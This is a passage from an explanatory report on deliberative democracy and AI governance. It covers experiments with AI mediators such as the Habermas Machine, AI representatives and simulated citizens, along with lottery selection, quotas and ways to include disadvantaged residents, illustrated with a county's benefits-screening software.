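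Interpreters can partly solve the problem of language in a global assembly. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people used them to deliberate online about climate change ahead of a UN summit. But agreeing on a text in many languages is harder than holding a conversation in them. The Swiss assembly worked in a single language, and its members approved only the French wording of their proposals. A global assembly would have to decide which language version was authoritative, and members might understand a word such as "safe" or "control" differently without any interpreter noticing.

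The Citizens' Track, a proposal to bring public deliberation into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, would involve many more people. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025 as a forum for governments and others. Davies's conversation in the English village hall was a trial for the track. Local groups could hold anything from a short community conversation to a full citizens' assembly, in their own languages, and pass on their conclusions. But the results would be harder to combine. A summary would misrepresent both a two-hour conversation among whoever turned up and a week's work by a group chosen by lottery if it counted them equally.

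A citizens' contribution to the Global Dialogue would also do little about enforcement, because the Dialogue can't write binding rules for governments, let alone companies. Citizens would be advising a body that itself only advises, which is L1 at best on the Democracy Levels scale. To reach a higher level, organizers would need commitments from the few governments with major AI developers in their territory, such as a promise to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date.

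Assemblies also take time. Snohomish County took about a year from the council's vote to the final report, and a global process would probably take longer. If an assembly is asked about the pace of AI, the question could change before the assembly answers it. It would do better to recommend conditions, such as which test results should delay a release, than to judge the models available at the time.

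Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes a faster process. In 2024, after a wave of scam advertisements featuring AI-generated celebrities, Taiwan texted 200,000 random phone numbers to invite people to deliberate on a response. About 450 people met online in small groups in March, and by July the legislature had passed a law that made platforms verify who was paying for advertisements. Tang was the minister in charge, and politicians already had good reason to act against the scams, so we can't tell from this account how much the deliberation affected the outcome. It does show that a lottery-based process can work at the pace of a legislature. Unlike Taiwan's process, a global assembly would have no single government that wanted an answer and no single legislature that could act on it.

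## Controlled experiments with AI in the deliberation

Controlled experiments can help distinguish the quality of a deliberation from the enthusiasm of the people it attracts, because researchers randomly assign participants to different processes. If the 450 or so people who joined Taiwan's deliberation on scam advertisements had praised it, their praise could have meant that the process was good or that it had attracted people who enjoy such events.

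If the county lets residents choose between a meeting with a human facilitator and one with an AI facilitator, people who like AI will tend to choose the AI, and their high ratings will partly reflect what they already thought. If the county instead finds 400 people who would accept either meeting and assigns each of them at random, both meetings will have roughly the same mix of enthusiasts and skeptics. A difference in ratings too large to be chance is then probably due to the meetings themselves. Researchers can also have everyone try every process in random order and compare the ratings each person gives to the different processes. Researchers can't learn from either design about the people who turned down the invitation.

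Most of the studies below report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.7 would move the average person past about 76 percent of the comparison group, an effect of 0.3 past about 62 percent, and an effect of 0.1 past about 54 percent.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiments tested the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) covers 5,734 participants. They worked in groups of up to five on questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the steps, which took about 15 minutes per question:

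1. Each member writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for instance 32.
3. Another model, which DeepMind trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings like votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the top drafts.
5. Members rank what they see and write critiques of the winner.
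6. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

Other participants acted as mediators and wrote statements for comparison. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, people preferred the AI's statement in 56 percent of cases and the human mediator's in 44 percent. The AI needed seconds to write a statement, while the human mediators needed several minutes. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups disagreed less after AI mediation, but not after unmediated discussion. The results held up in a sample that matched the UK population.

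The system's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, but after the critiques it gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. A claimant who is alone in a group of five might welcome this, though the other four might be annoyed if they knew about it.

How much weight a minority gets depends partly on how the system counts the predicted votes. Suppose five county residents discuss benefit screening, and the model predicts these ratings out of 10 for two drafts:

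| Draft | Four residents, each | Fifth resident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI screening with a yearly audit | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| AI screening with a caseworker's signature on every refusal | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The yearly audit wins a ranked vote by four to one and has the higher average. The caseworker's signature wins if only the least satisfied member counts. DeepMind's researchers tried both the averaging rule and the least-satisfied rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, and Tessler and colleagues regard the counting rule as something designers can adjust openly. But the county would have to choose the rule before the meeting, and residents would need to know which one.

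A fair voting rule also can't correct inaccurate predictions of participants' preferences. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English or another language, so a draft that suits those people could lose the simulated election and never reach the group. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

### Is a popular statement a good one?

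*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) collects several objections to the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, since Habermas treated some consensus as a precondition for good discussion and didn't want discussion organized around producing it. Palomo Hernández objects that the training data, the target and the counting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart add that such a technical fix can take the politics out of political questions and bypass the organizations that normally argue about them.

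*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) argues that members may endorse a statement because they reasoned their way to it, or because the model produced wording that nobody minded. Their rankings would look the same in both cases.

A small experiment with a different system suggests this problem is real. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 American students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring workers from abroad. An AI had interviewed 90 people about these subjects, and a language model predicted how many of them would support each draft. Some students could click on an interviewee and hear 60 to 90 seconds of that person's reasons. The others saw only the distribution of predicted support.

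Both groups of students reached about 70 to 75 percent predicted support. But those who had heard the reasons acknowledged opposing views more often in their statements (0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1) and reported understanding others better, by 0.82 standard deviations. One student who had heard no reasons described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself". A writer can therefore raise predicted support by being vague as well as by compromising.

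The Habermas Machine is partly protected against this because real people rank and criticize its drafts and can reject an empty one. Participants found its statements informative. Still, Tessler and colleagues concede that a system designed to win endorsement might produce short, bland statements in much larger groups.

They also acknowledge that participants never talk to one another. People may be franker when nobody is watching, but they have little chance to develop trust or empathy. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if all five members wrongly believed that the county's software could stop payments without a caseworker, the group statement could repeat the mistake. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the 2024 results, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation.

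*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The person could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. The partners of people with the assistant rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's policy positions changed. The assistant has a different aim from a system that writes a joint statement, and would be more useful to a county that wants claimants and fraud investigators to understand each other.

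To involve more people, Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every layer. The proposal is untested, and layers can distort a vote. If every layer chose between two drafts by majority, a draft could win with support from six of ten residents at six of ten tables in six of ten clusters, or 216 of the 1,000. A final vote by all the residents would catch the error.

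### Would people come?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested how the prospect of AI affects people who haven't yet joined a deliberation. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 Germans from an Ipsos online panel, with quotas to match the population. Each respondent read descriptions of six deliberation tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarizing contributions, checking facts and translating. AI performed the task in three of the descriptions and humans in the other three. After each description, respondents rated their interest in taking part and the quality they expected.

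Interest was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations) when AI did the task, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). Both differences are small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some people showed little or no such penalty, including those who saw large benefits and few risks in AI and those who thought it could have humanlike traits. The penalty for interest grew by 0.13 points for each additional point of perceived AI risk, so someone who rated the risk two points above average would show a penalty of about 0.56. Respondents were also particularly wary of AI that summarizes or combines opinions, as the Habermas Machine does. They didn't mind AI checking facts, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch considered AI less suited to that task.

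These results don't necessarily contradict the satisfaction of the Habermas Machine's participants. The Germans were judging an event they had only read about, while the British participants had already agreed to join an online study and were comparing finished texts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that direct experience may make people more supportive, but point out that people have to decide whether to take part before they have that experience.

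If skeptics stay home, AI deliberation will also look better than it is. Suppose 200 residents would attend an ordinary meeting. Half would rate an AI-run meeting 8 out of 10 and half would rate it 4, for an average of 6. If half of the skeptics stay home, the attendees' average rises to 6.7, although nobody likes the meeting any better. The county could measure both effects by sending invitations that mention either a human or an AI facilitator, chosen at random, and counting who turns up. German attitudes may also have shifted since early 2025, as more people have used AI.

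### Do people accept a decision they voted against?

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, measured losers' consent directly, by asking people about a decision that had gone against them. The experiment had 181 American participants from Prolific, with a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. It crossed two features, an AI interview and a visualization, so there were four groups:

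| | Saw the visualization | Saw only the result |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| Did no interview | 44 people | 47 people |

The interview was a 45-minute spoken conversation about the person's life, experiences and views on work. In a later session, everyone voted on three proposals, none of them about AI: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and strongly prioritizing domestic hiring.

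The visualization placed interviewees on a chart according to a language model's estimate of how strongly they would support the proposal. Participants had to open three profiles from across the range, listen to excerpts in each person's own voice and guess how that person would vote. On average they opened about four profiles and listened for six minutes. Everyone then read that the majority had decided the other way.

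Seeing the visualization had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they had learned about the topic | 0.93 | 0.63 to 1.23 |
| Understood how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trusted the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Would comply with it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Felt their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
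| Changed their support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

The effects on trust and understanding are large, and participants came to trust decisions they still disagreed with. They also saw people with other views as more rational and more worthy of respect, but were not reliably more curious about them or more willing to engage with them. One participant worried that a conversation with someone on the other side wouldn't end well. The evidence for an effect on compliance, which matters most to a government, is weaker because it misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

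The figures in the table apply to people who hadn't done the interview. Among those who had, the effect on trust was 0.53 lower:

0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18

Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing. If they are right, the county should expect claimants who have shared more with it to be more disappointed when they lose. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had little effect on most other outcomes. Its effects are also less certain than the visualization's, because the interviewed participants were returning for a second session while the others were new recruits, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

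The experiment can't show which part of the visualization worked. Participants who saw it got the spread of opinion, life stories, recordings and questions to reflect on, while the comparison group got only the result. One participant complained that "the majority supported this" isn't a reason. A page explaining why people voted as they did might have produced much of the effect, and would be a good comparison for the next experiment.

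Because every participant lost every vote, the study also can't show whether the visualization narrowed the gap between winners and losers. The participants had little at stake. Someone who disagrees with an imaginary decision about the minimum wage can accept losing more easily than a claimant whose rent depends on the county's software.

The votes were simulated. To make each participant lose, the software displayed a selection of interviewees whose predicted views opposed that person's. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a group that opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real. One stopped worrying after hearing their own recording and concluding, correctly, that the profiles belonged to real people, although the researchers had still fixed the result.

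This was a reasonable way to run the experiment, but it also shows that a well-designed display can raise a decision's perceived legitimacy even when the decision has no normative legitimacy. A county department could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. An independent auditor should therefore check that the display includes everyone who took part and that the totals are correct.

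### Sending an AI representative

People using the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a system of AI representatives, argues that AI mediation saves time for mediators but not for participants. A representative would attend in a person's place, so a claimant with two jobs could be represented in ten discussions.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find this acceptable. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, recruited 746 Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each person tried three processes for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. On the topic of AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent to the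 use of personal data. The researchers randomized the topics and the order of the processes.

| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| AI representative | An agent interviewed the person, then spoke for them in a debate among agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

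Most participants preferred to speak for themselves, and they preferred a representative to a single AI. Anthis and colleagues calculate that representatives recovered 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. These percentages do not mean that 68 percent of people were satisfied. They compare two gains over the single AI, and they vary with the question:

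| Measure | Gain from speaking | Gain from a representative | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Ratings given during the process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |

The last two percentages come from dividing the published gains in the same way. Representatives compared most favorably on fairness, where the difference between having one and speaking in person was small enough to be due to chance.

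The name "direct discussion" is misleading, because the other four participants were AI agents playing invented people. The experiment therefore shows that people would rather join a discussion with AI agents than send an agent in their place. It doesn't show how either option compares with talking with other people. When asked about that, participants split evenly between a representative and a discussion with other humans, which they had not tried. Some found the AI agents hard to keep up with, which may have lowered the ratings for direct discussion.

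Participants generally agreed that their representative had expressed their opinions accurately. Inaccuracy did not explain the satisfaction gap, because people who felt well represented still preferred to speak. Some missed having any control after the interview, and one wrote that their representative had been "steamrolled". Speaking also changed people's own budgets slightly more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 for people who were represented, who weren't there to hear a good argument and reconsider.

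The budgets were also imaginary, and nobody lost money or a vote. The fairness ratings measure how people felt about a demonstration, so they are not evidence that people who lost out would accept a real decision made by agents.

### How agents gain influence

In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates in which both the agents and the people they represented were simulations. They varied the agents' instructions at random and measured how close each simulated person's preferred budget came to the group's final one:

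similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

Suppose a person wants to divide the money 70, 10, 10 and 10, and the group settles on 40, 20, 20 and 20. The differences are 30, 10, 10 and 10, which add up to 60, so the similarity is 70.

Agents instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers gained influence. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while those on Mistral Large had less than the rest. Arguing from logic rather than personal stories made no detectable difference. With almost 6,000 debates, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so the results are better evidence that the other factors matter than that any one of them would decide an outcome.

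The debates gave every agent one message per round and hid who it represented, which should have reduced the advantages of status that Lynn Sanders found in juries. Talkative agents still had an advantage. A resident who knew this could tell their agent to write at length and refuse to compromise, and a company could tell thousands of agents to do the same. In the study with real people, 80 percent were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. Organizers could limit the total words per agent, rotate the speaking order and run every agent on the same model. Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget but have not tested one.

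### How closely simulated people match real ones

An AI representative is based on an interview with a person who chose to take part, while a simulated participant is based on a description of someone who may not exist. Researchers have begun to use simulations to try out policies before asking the public.

Models can imitate individuals fairly well when they have a lot of material about them. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) cites a study that built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people did two weeks later. If people repeated their own answers 80 percent of the time, the agents would have matched the original answers 68 percent of the time. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the model's predictions matched interviewees' stated positions on the three work policies 82 percent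 of the time.

Simulations built from a list of traits are less convincing. Das and colleagues used a survey of adult skills to create 3,200 AI agents simulating Canadians, then asked them to rate 20 policies in Canada's national AI strategy. The agents supported the policy in 99.5 percent of the ratings. The researchers also paired agents that had rated a policy low with agents that had rated it high, and the second speaker began by agreeing in 91.6 percent of those conversations. The researchers may have encouraged this by instructing agents to respond to the other speaker's point and add something new.

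Das and colleagues do not present the ratings as estimates of public opinion, and readers should not treat them as such. The simulation was more useful for finding practical obstacles. Agents modeled on people who had never used a digital device supported the policies in 90.4 percent of their ratings but expected to benefit in only 12.3 percent. Their responses included requests for phone lines, paper forms and in-person help. Only 48 of the 3,200 personas fell into this group, but a real consultation should raise the same points with people who are offline.

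Groups of simulated people also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues first let agents write policy statements freely, all 1,000 debates ended at the earliest possible round because every agent was already satisfied. The researchers then had the agents divide a budget instead, so that giving more to one priority meant giving less to another. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a comparison with 100 human groups.

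Flechtner made the most detailed comparison, with 1,320 runs in which five agents discussed topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. In another 660 runs, which served as a baseline, the agents answered the same questions twice without any discussion. One of the measures was the Deliberative Reason Index, which checks whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their views on the arguments are and how similar their policy rankings are, both as correlations. The index is

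1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Suppose two residents largely agree on the arguments about AI screening (0.8) but rank the options quite differently (0.2). The gap is 0.6, and the index for that pair is −0.2. If discussion brings their rankings into line with their reasons and the gap falls to 0.2, the index rises to 0.6. Two people who disagree about everything can score well if their different conclusions follow from their different reasons.

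| | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Difference between members' views beforehand | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that difference after discussion | +0.3 to +0.4 | −1.2 |

The agents were about as polite and as ready to give reasons as people. But their views started only about a third as far apart, and discussion did less to connect their reasons to their conclusions. The gains were largest on a practical question about a bridge and were negative on contested questions, such as Swiss healthcare reform. In a pilot, Flechtner gave agents personalities based on real assembly members' answers. This made their views more varied than those of human groups, but the index still did not rise.

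The comparison favors the assembly members in some ways, since they had more time and heard from experts, while the agents had two rounds of conversation. The tests also used models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones might do better. For now, polite agreement among simulated residents is weak evidence that real residents would agree.

### Why a simulation cannot consent

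Better models would not remove the other objection to simulated participants. Even if a model could predict with perfect accuracy that a claimant would accept the county's screening policy after hearing the arguments, the claimant would not have accepted it. Similarly, a bank can't charge you interest on a loan you haven't taken out, even if it correctly predicts that you would take one out.

Losers' consent depends on whether people comply, appeal, protest or vote out the county board when a decision they opposed applies to them. A simulated claimant loses no rent money and can do none of these things. It also can't refuse to take part, as some Canadian civil society groups did when they thought their government's consultation was unfair. A simulation of those groups would have counted them as participants and missed their main objection.

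Lawyers and elected officials speak for people who aren't in the room, but clients choose their lawyers and can dismiss them, and voters can replace officials. An AI representative could come closer to this standard if the person it represents authorized it for a particular discussion, saw what it said and could correct or withdraw it before the result became final. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, the agent went ahead after a short interview, and the person couldn't step in.

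The county could still use simulations, as long as it did not count their answers as votes. It could test a questionnaire on simulated claimants to find confusing wording, or let a new facilitator practice with a simulated angry participant. The simulations might also produce objections that the briefing papers missed, which the county could then take to real claimants.

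## Who takes part and who is left out

The county has to reach real claimants before it can take an objection to them, and those with the most at stake are often the hardest to reach. People can be left out at three stages. A claimant may never be invited or may be unable to attend, may attend but be ignored, or may be heard but have no effect on the decision. Each stage needs a different remedy, since free childcare won't help someone the facilitator ignores, and a skilled facilitator can't help if officials never read the report.

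### Getting an invitation and being able to accept it

A lottery can select only people who are on the list it draws from. Steel, Bolduc and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Representation and Diversity in Deliberative Minipublics*, point out that some deliberative polls have sampled from voter rolls, which leave out people whom unfair rules have kept from registering. Address lists miss people without a stable home.

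Among people who get a letter, some groups accept more often than others. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?*, a review of participation in AI, that invitations typically don't reach the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no time to look for such opportunities or don't belong to the right networks.

Recruiting online also makes it harder to reach people on the other side of the digital divide, those without internet access or the skills to use it. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams the company funded to test ways of gathering public input. Most had serious difficulty recruiting across the divide. Some also found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. Missing people who are offline can bias a consultation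 on any subject, but when the subject is AI, it predictably skews the results toward favorable views.

### How a lottery with quotas works

Some groups accept invitations more often than others, so organizers use quotas to correct for this. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes how software draws the panel at random from the volunteers, within limits on how many seats each group may have.

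Steel and colleagues give a simple example. Organizers invite 1,000 people and 100 accept, of whom 60 are women and 40 are men. The panel has 50 seats, half for each. The chances of selection are then

women: 25/60 ≈ 42 percent

men: 25/40 ≈ 63 percent

When a lottery uses quotas to correct for who volunteered, volunteers can't all have the same chance of being selected, according to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025). Software can at best make their chances as equal as the quotas allow.

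Quotas protect only the groups that organizers list. If the county sets quotas for age, sex and education, the number of disabled members is left to chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) presents a method intended to make that chance fairer by staying as close to an ordinary draw as the quotas permit. An earlier method kept individual chances as equal as possible but chose among only a few possible panels, so some volunteers could be much more or less likely to be selected together than in an ordinary draw. The newer method also leaves organizers less room to favor anyone but, like any method, cannot select people who never joined the pool.

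The balance of members can change again after the draw. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) found that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 assemblies. Some organizers therefore select extra members from groups whose members have tended to drop out in the past. Snohomish County, where members also dropped out, might have benefited from this.

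### A small group in an assembly of 40

The typical mini-public is small. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, found a median of 40 members in the OECD's database. Suppose 3 percent of the county's residents receive disability benefits. In a random assembly of 40 they would expect

40 × 0.03 = 1.2 seats

and the chance that they get none is

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

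There is also a 37 percent chance of exactly one member, and only about a one in three chance of two or more. A lone member has to speak for everyone on disability benefits, and nobody else in the room can say that their experience was different.

The odds are worse if people in the group are less likely to volunteer. The right-hand column assumes that they accept invitations half as often as everyone else, and that the organizers set no quota for them:

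| Seats | Expected seats, equal acceptance | Chance of none, equal acceptance | Chance of none, half the acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.2 | 30% | 54% |
| 100 | 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 200 | 6 | 0.2% | 5% |

A quota of two seats would solve this problem for one group, but the county couldn't do the same for every combination of traits. Six traits with three values each produce 3⁶, or 729, combinations (*Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, 2026). Separate quotas for each trait don't guarantee that combinations are represented. An assembly could fill its seats for women and its seats for disabled people without including any disabled women.

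*Temporal Panel Selection* proposes that places with a permanent assembly spread representation over successive panels. Over ten panels of 40, a group that makes up 3 percent of the population could have about 12 of the 400 seats. This is fair over the years, but it does little for the group if none of its members are on the panel that discusses benefits software.

Some practitioners rely on a supermajority rule, like Snohomish County's 80 percent, to make up for a small sample. In *How representative is it really?*, an exchange with those practitioners, Spada and Peixoto reply that pressure for consensus can stifle criticism and favor the status quo. The rule also doesn't help people who are absent, because 40 members can agree unanimously on a policy that will never apply to any of them.

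### Comparing the remedies

Organizers have several ways to bring in people whom a simple lottery would miss:

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | A small group may get no members by chance | Organizers have to decide which groups qualify |
| Extra invitations | A group accepts less often than others | Organizers need a good estimate of its acceptance rate |
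| Extra seats (oversampling) | One or two members may be isolated | The group has more than its share of votes |
| A separate meeting before the joint one | People may not speak freely in front of the majority | It takes more of their time |
| Payment | Members lose wages | It could count as income and reduce someone's benefits |
| Interpretation | Members don't share a language | It is expensive and rarely covers every language |
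| Childcare and transport | Members care for others or live far away | They don't help people who can't get time off work |

According to DemocracyNext's *Does Multilingualism in Citizens Assemblies Work*, the European Union's citizens' panels have achieved good results with interpretation in all 24 of the EU's official languages. But a migrant who speaks none of those languages would still need a separate interpreter.

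The main objection to oversampling is that it gives people unequal chances of taking part. For Fishkin, random selection expresses political equality because every citizen has the same chance. If the county gives people on disability benefits 6 of 40 seats, each of them has a far better chance of taking part than their neighbors.

Steel and colleagues reply that the chances were never equal, because lists leave people out and some groups accept invitations less often. If a group is 5 percent of the population and accepts half as often as others, sending it 10 percent of the invitations brings its members closer to an equal chance. This is a strong defense of extra invitations, but giving a group five times its share of the seats needs a different argument.

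Steel and colleagues argue that whether a sample should match the public depends on the purpose of the meeting. A deliberative poll estimates what the whole public would think, so its sample should match the public. A meeting that explores a range of views has less reason to do so. Suppose a panel of 50 is meant to include 15 viewpoints, and two of them account for 80 percent of the population. Those two would hold 40 seats on a proportional panel, leaving ten for the other 13, so at least three viewpoints would be missing.

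A poll can include extra people from a small group without giving the group extra influence on the result, by weighting the answers. If six of 40 participants come from a group that is 3 percent of the population, their answers each get a weight of 0.2 and everyone else's get about 1.14. The group then has six people in the discussion but counts for 3 percent of the result. An assembly that votes on recommendations could publish the group's votes separately, so the county could also see whether the people most affected had agreed.

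Oversampling could still reduce public trust in an assembly. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, a survey experiment with 1,308 people, found that involving a mini-public made people see a decision as more legitimate, but even a small bias in its membership substantially reduced this gain, and a larger bias could erase it. People might be more forgiving if the county explained why it had given claimants extra seats.

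Spada and Peixoto argue that organizers should stop claiming that small panels represent everyone. They suggest using these panels to fix particular failures of inclusion instead. Following this advice, the county could convene 40 claimants, call them a claimants' panel, and use a survey to measure what residents as a whole think.

### In the room but not heard

People who take part may still not be heard, mainly for the reasons Sanders and Young give: people defer to status and give calm argument more weight than testimony. Technology can also contribute. Rappler, one of OpenAI's grant teams, held focus groups in the Philippines and found it hard to transcribe Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon with speech recognition software. If an AI system then summarizes the discussion from a poor transcript, people who spoke at length may hardly appear in the summary.

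EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded project, focuses on people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once, such as by disability, poverty and migration status. They can face barriers that would remain if only one of these disadvantages were addressed. A disabled migrant may need a ramp, an interpreter and a facilitator who doesn't assume that someone who speaks slowly in a second language has little to say.

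The project planned three pilot assemblies, all on housing. Lopes, in *EU-CIEMBLY Project*, describes what each one tests:

| Pilot | Date in 2026 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Colchester, UK | February–March | Letting affected communities help design the assembly |
| Cyprus | April–May | Recruitment and content aimed at people disadvantaged in several ways |
| Online, across Europe | Due in November | A separate assembly for people deeply affected by the issue |

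Facilitators in all three learn to value different ways of communicating, notice who has power in the room and examine their own assumptions. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), a report from the EU's research news service on the project's policy brief, lists further support such as childcare, transport and digital training. After recruiting participants, organizers should also keep checking during the assembly that everyone can take part.

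The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is still limited. The brief came out in September, before the last pilot was due to run. Because the pilots differ in place, scale and format as well as remedy, comparing them won't show which remedy works best.

A separate meeting is the most contested of these ideas. EU-CIEMBLY's *Theoretical models for an intersectional and inclusive citizens’ assembly* supports it as a safe place for people to work out their views without pressure from the majority. But if claimants meet only one another, no fraud investigator or taxpayer hears them, and they never have to answer the other side. Holding a joint meeting afterward avoids most of this problem. The claimants can bring an agreed list of points to it, so less depends on whether any one of them is confident enough to speak.

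### Heard without any influence

People can speak freely without influencing decisions. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts in 2022 and early 2023. They concluded that the companies' approach to participation was piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. Interviewees described participation as expensive, scattered among teams and hard to plan for a general-purpose system, which anyone might use. Companies also had no incentive to be open about it.

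The interviews took place before Meta's forums on AI and Anthropic's 81,000 interviews, so what they found about how many people companies consult is out of date. The finding about power is less dated, because neither company has named a change to an AI model that resulted from those exercises.

An AI project can involve many people without giving them much influence. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labeled pictures that helped launch modern image recognition, relied on more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries, according to Birhane and colleagues. The workers checked labels, which gave them no say in what anyone built with the pictures.

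A fair vote can also leave a minority without influence. In another of OpenAI's projects, each session included a few people who strongly opposed restricting what an AI assistant would answer. They were heard, but they lost every majority vote. Whether that is unfair depends on what the majority owes them.

### An atlas of 131 projects

Mushkani's catalog, also an online atlas, gives the widest view of where people take part in building and governing AI. Of its 131 projects, 35 are in the United States, 16 in the United Kingdom, 13 in Canada and seven in Kenya. Those four countries have 71 projects, or 54 percent of the total. All of Asia has 11, and Latin America has seven.

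The atlas also records the stages of a system's life at which people took part. Many projects appear at more than one stage:

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Deciding what problem to solve | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

People outside the engineering team tend to take part before a model is built and after it is finished. This may be reasonable, since residents are better placed to decide the purpose of software for welfare benefits than to adjust its code. But engineers also make value judgments during training, such as whether missing a case of fraud is as bad as making a false accusation, and few of the documented projects let anyone else take part at that stage.

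*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a Montréal project that worked with 30 community organizations over two years to train an image generator to draw more inclusive public spaces. The organizations supplied 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria, and participants made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. When residents later compared the retrained model with the original, they preferred the retrained model in 700 judgments and the original in 300, but had no preference in 1,100, more than half of the total.

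The atlas is incomplete. Its compilers searched mainly in English and German, so a project documented only in Portuguese or Hindi was much less likely to be included. Projects with a communications team or a legal duty to publish are also easier to find. Kenya's high position may partly reflect how much of its public life takes place in English. The United States might well lead a complete list too, but the atlas can't show by how much.

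The atlas's totals also depend on which projects qualify. It includes a project only if documents describe a way for people to influence decisions, which rules out many of the weakest exercises. It lists 39 community-led projects and only six public consultations, but these counts don't show that communities run AI projects more often than governments consult the public.

### When the community holds the authority

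In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, te reo Māori, over ten days. According to Birhane and colleagues, this was enough to build tools such as speech recognition and spell-checkers. To stop companies from using the recordings, the community adopted data sovereignty protocols, rules that let Māori decide how the data is used. Any technology built with the recordings must be built by Māori and primarily benefit them.

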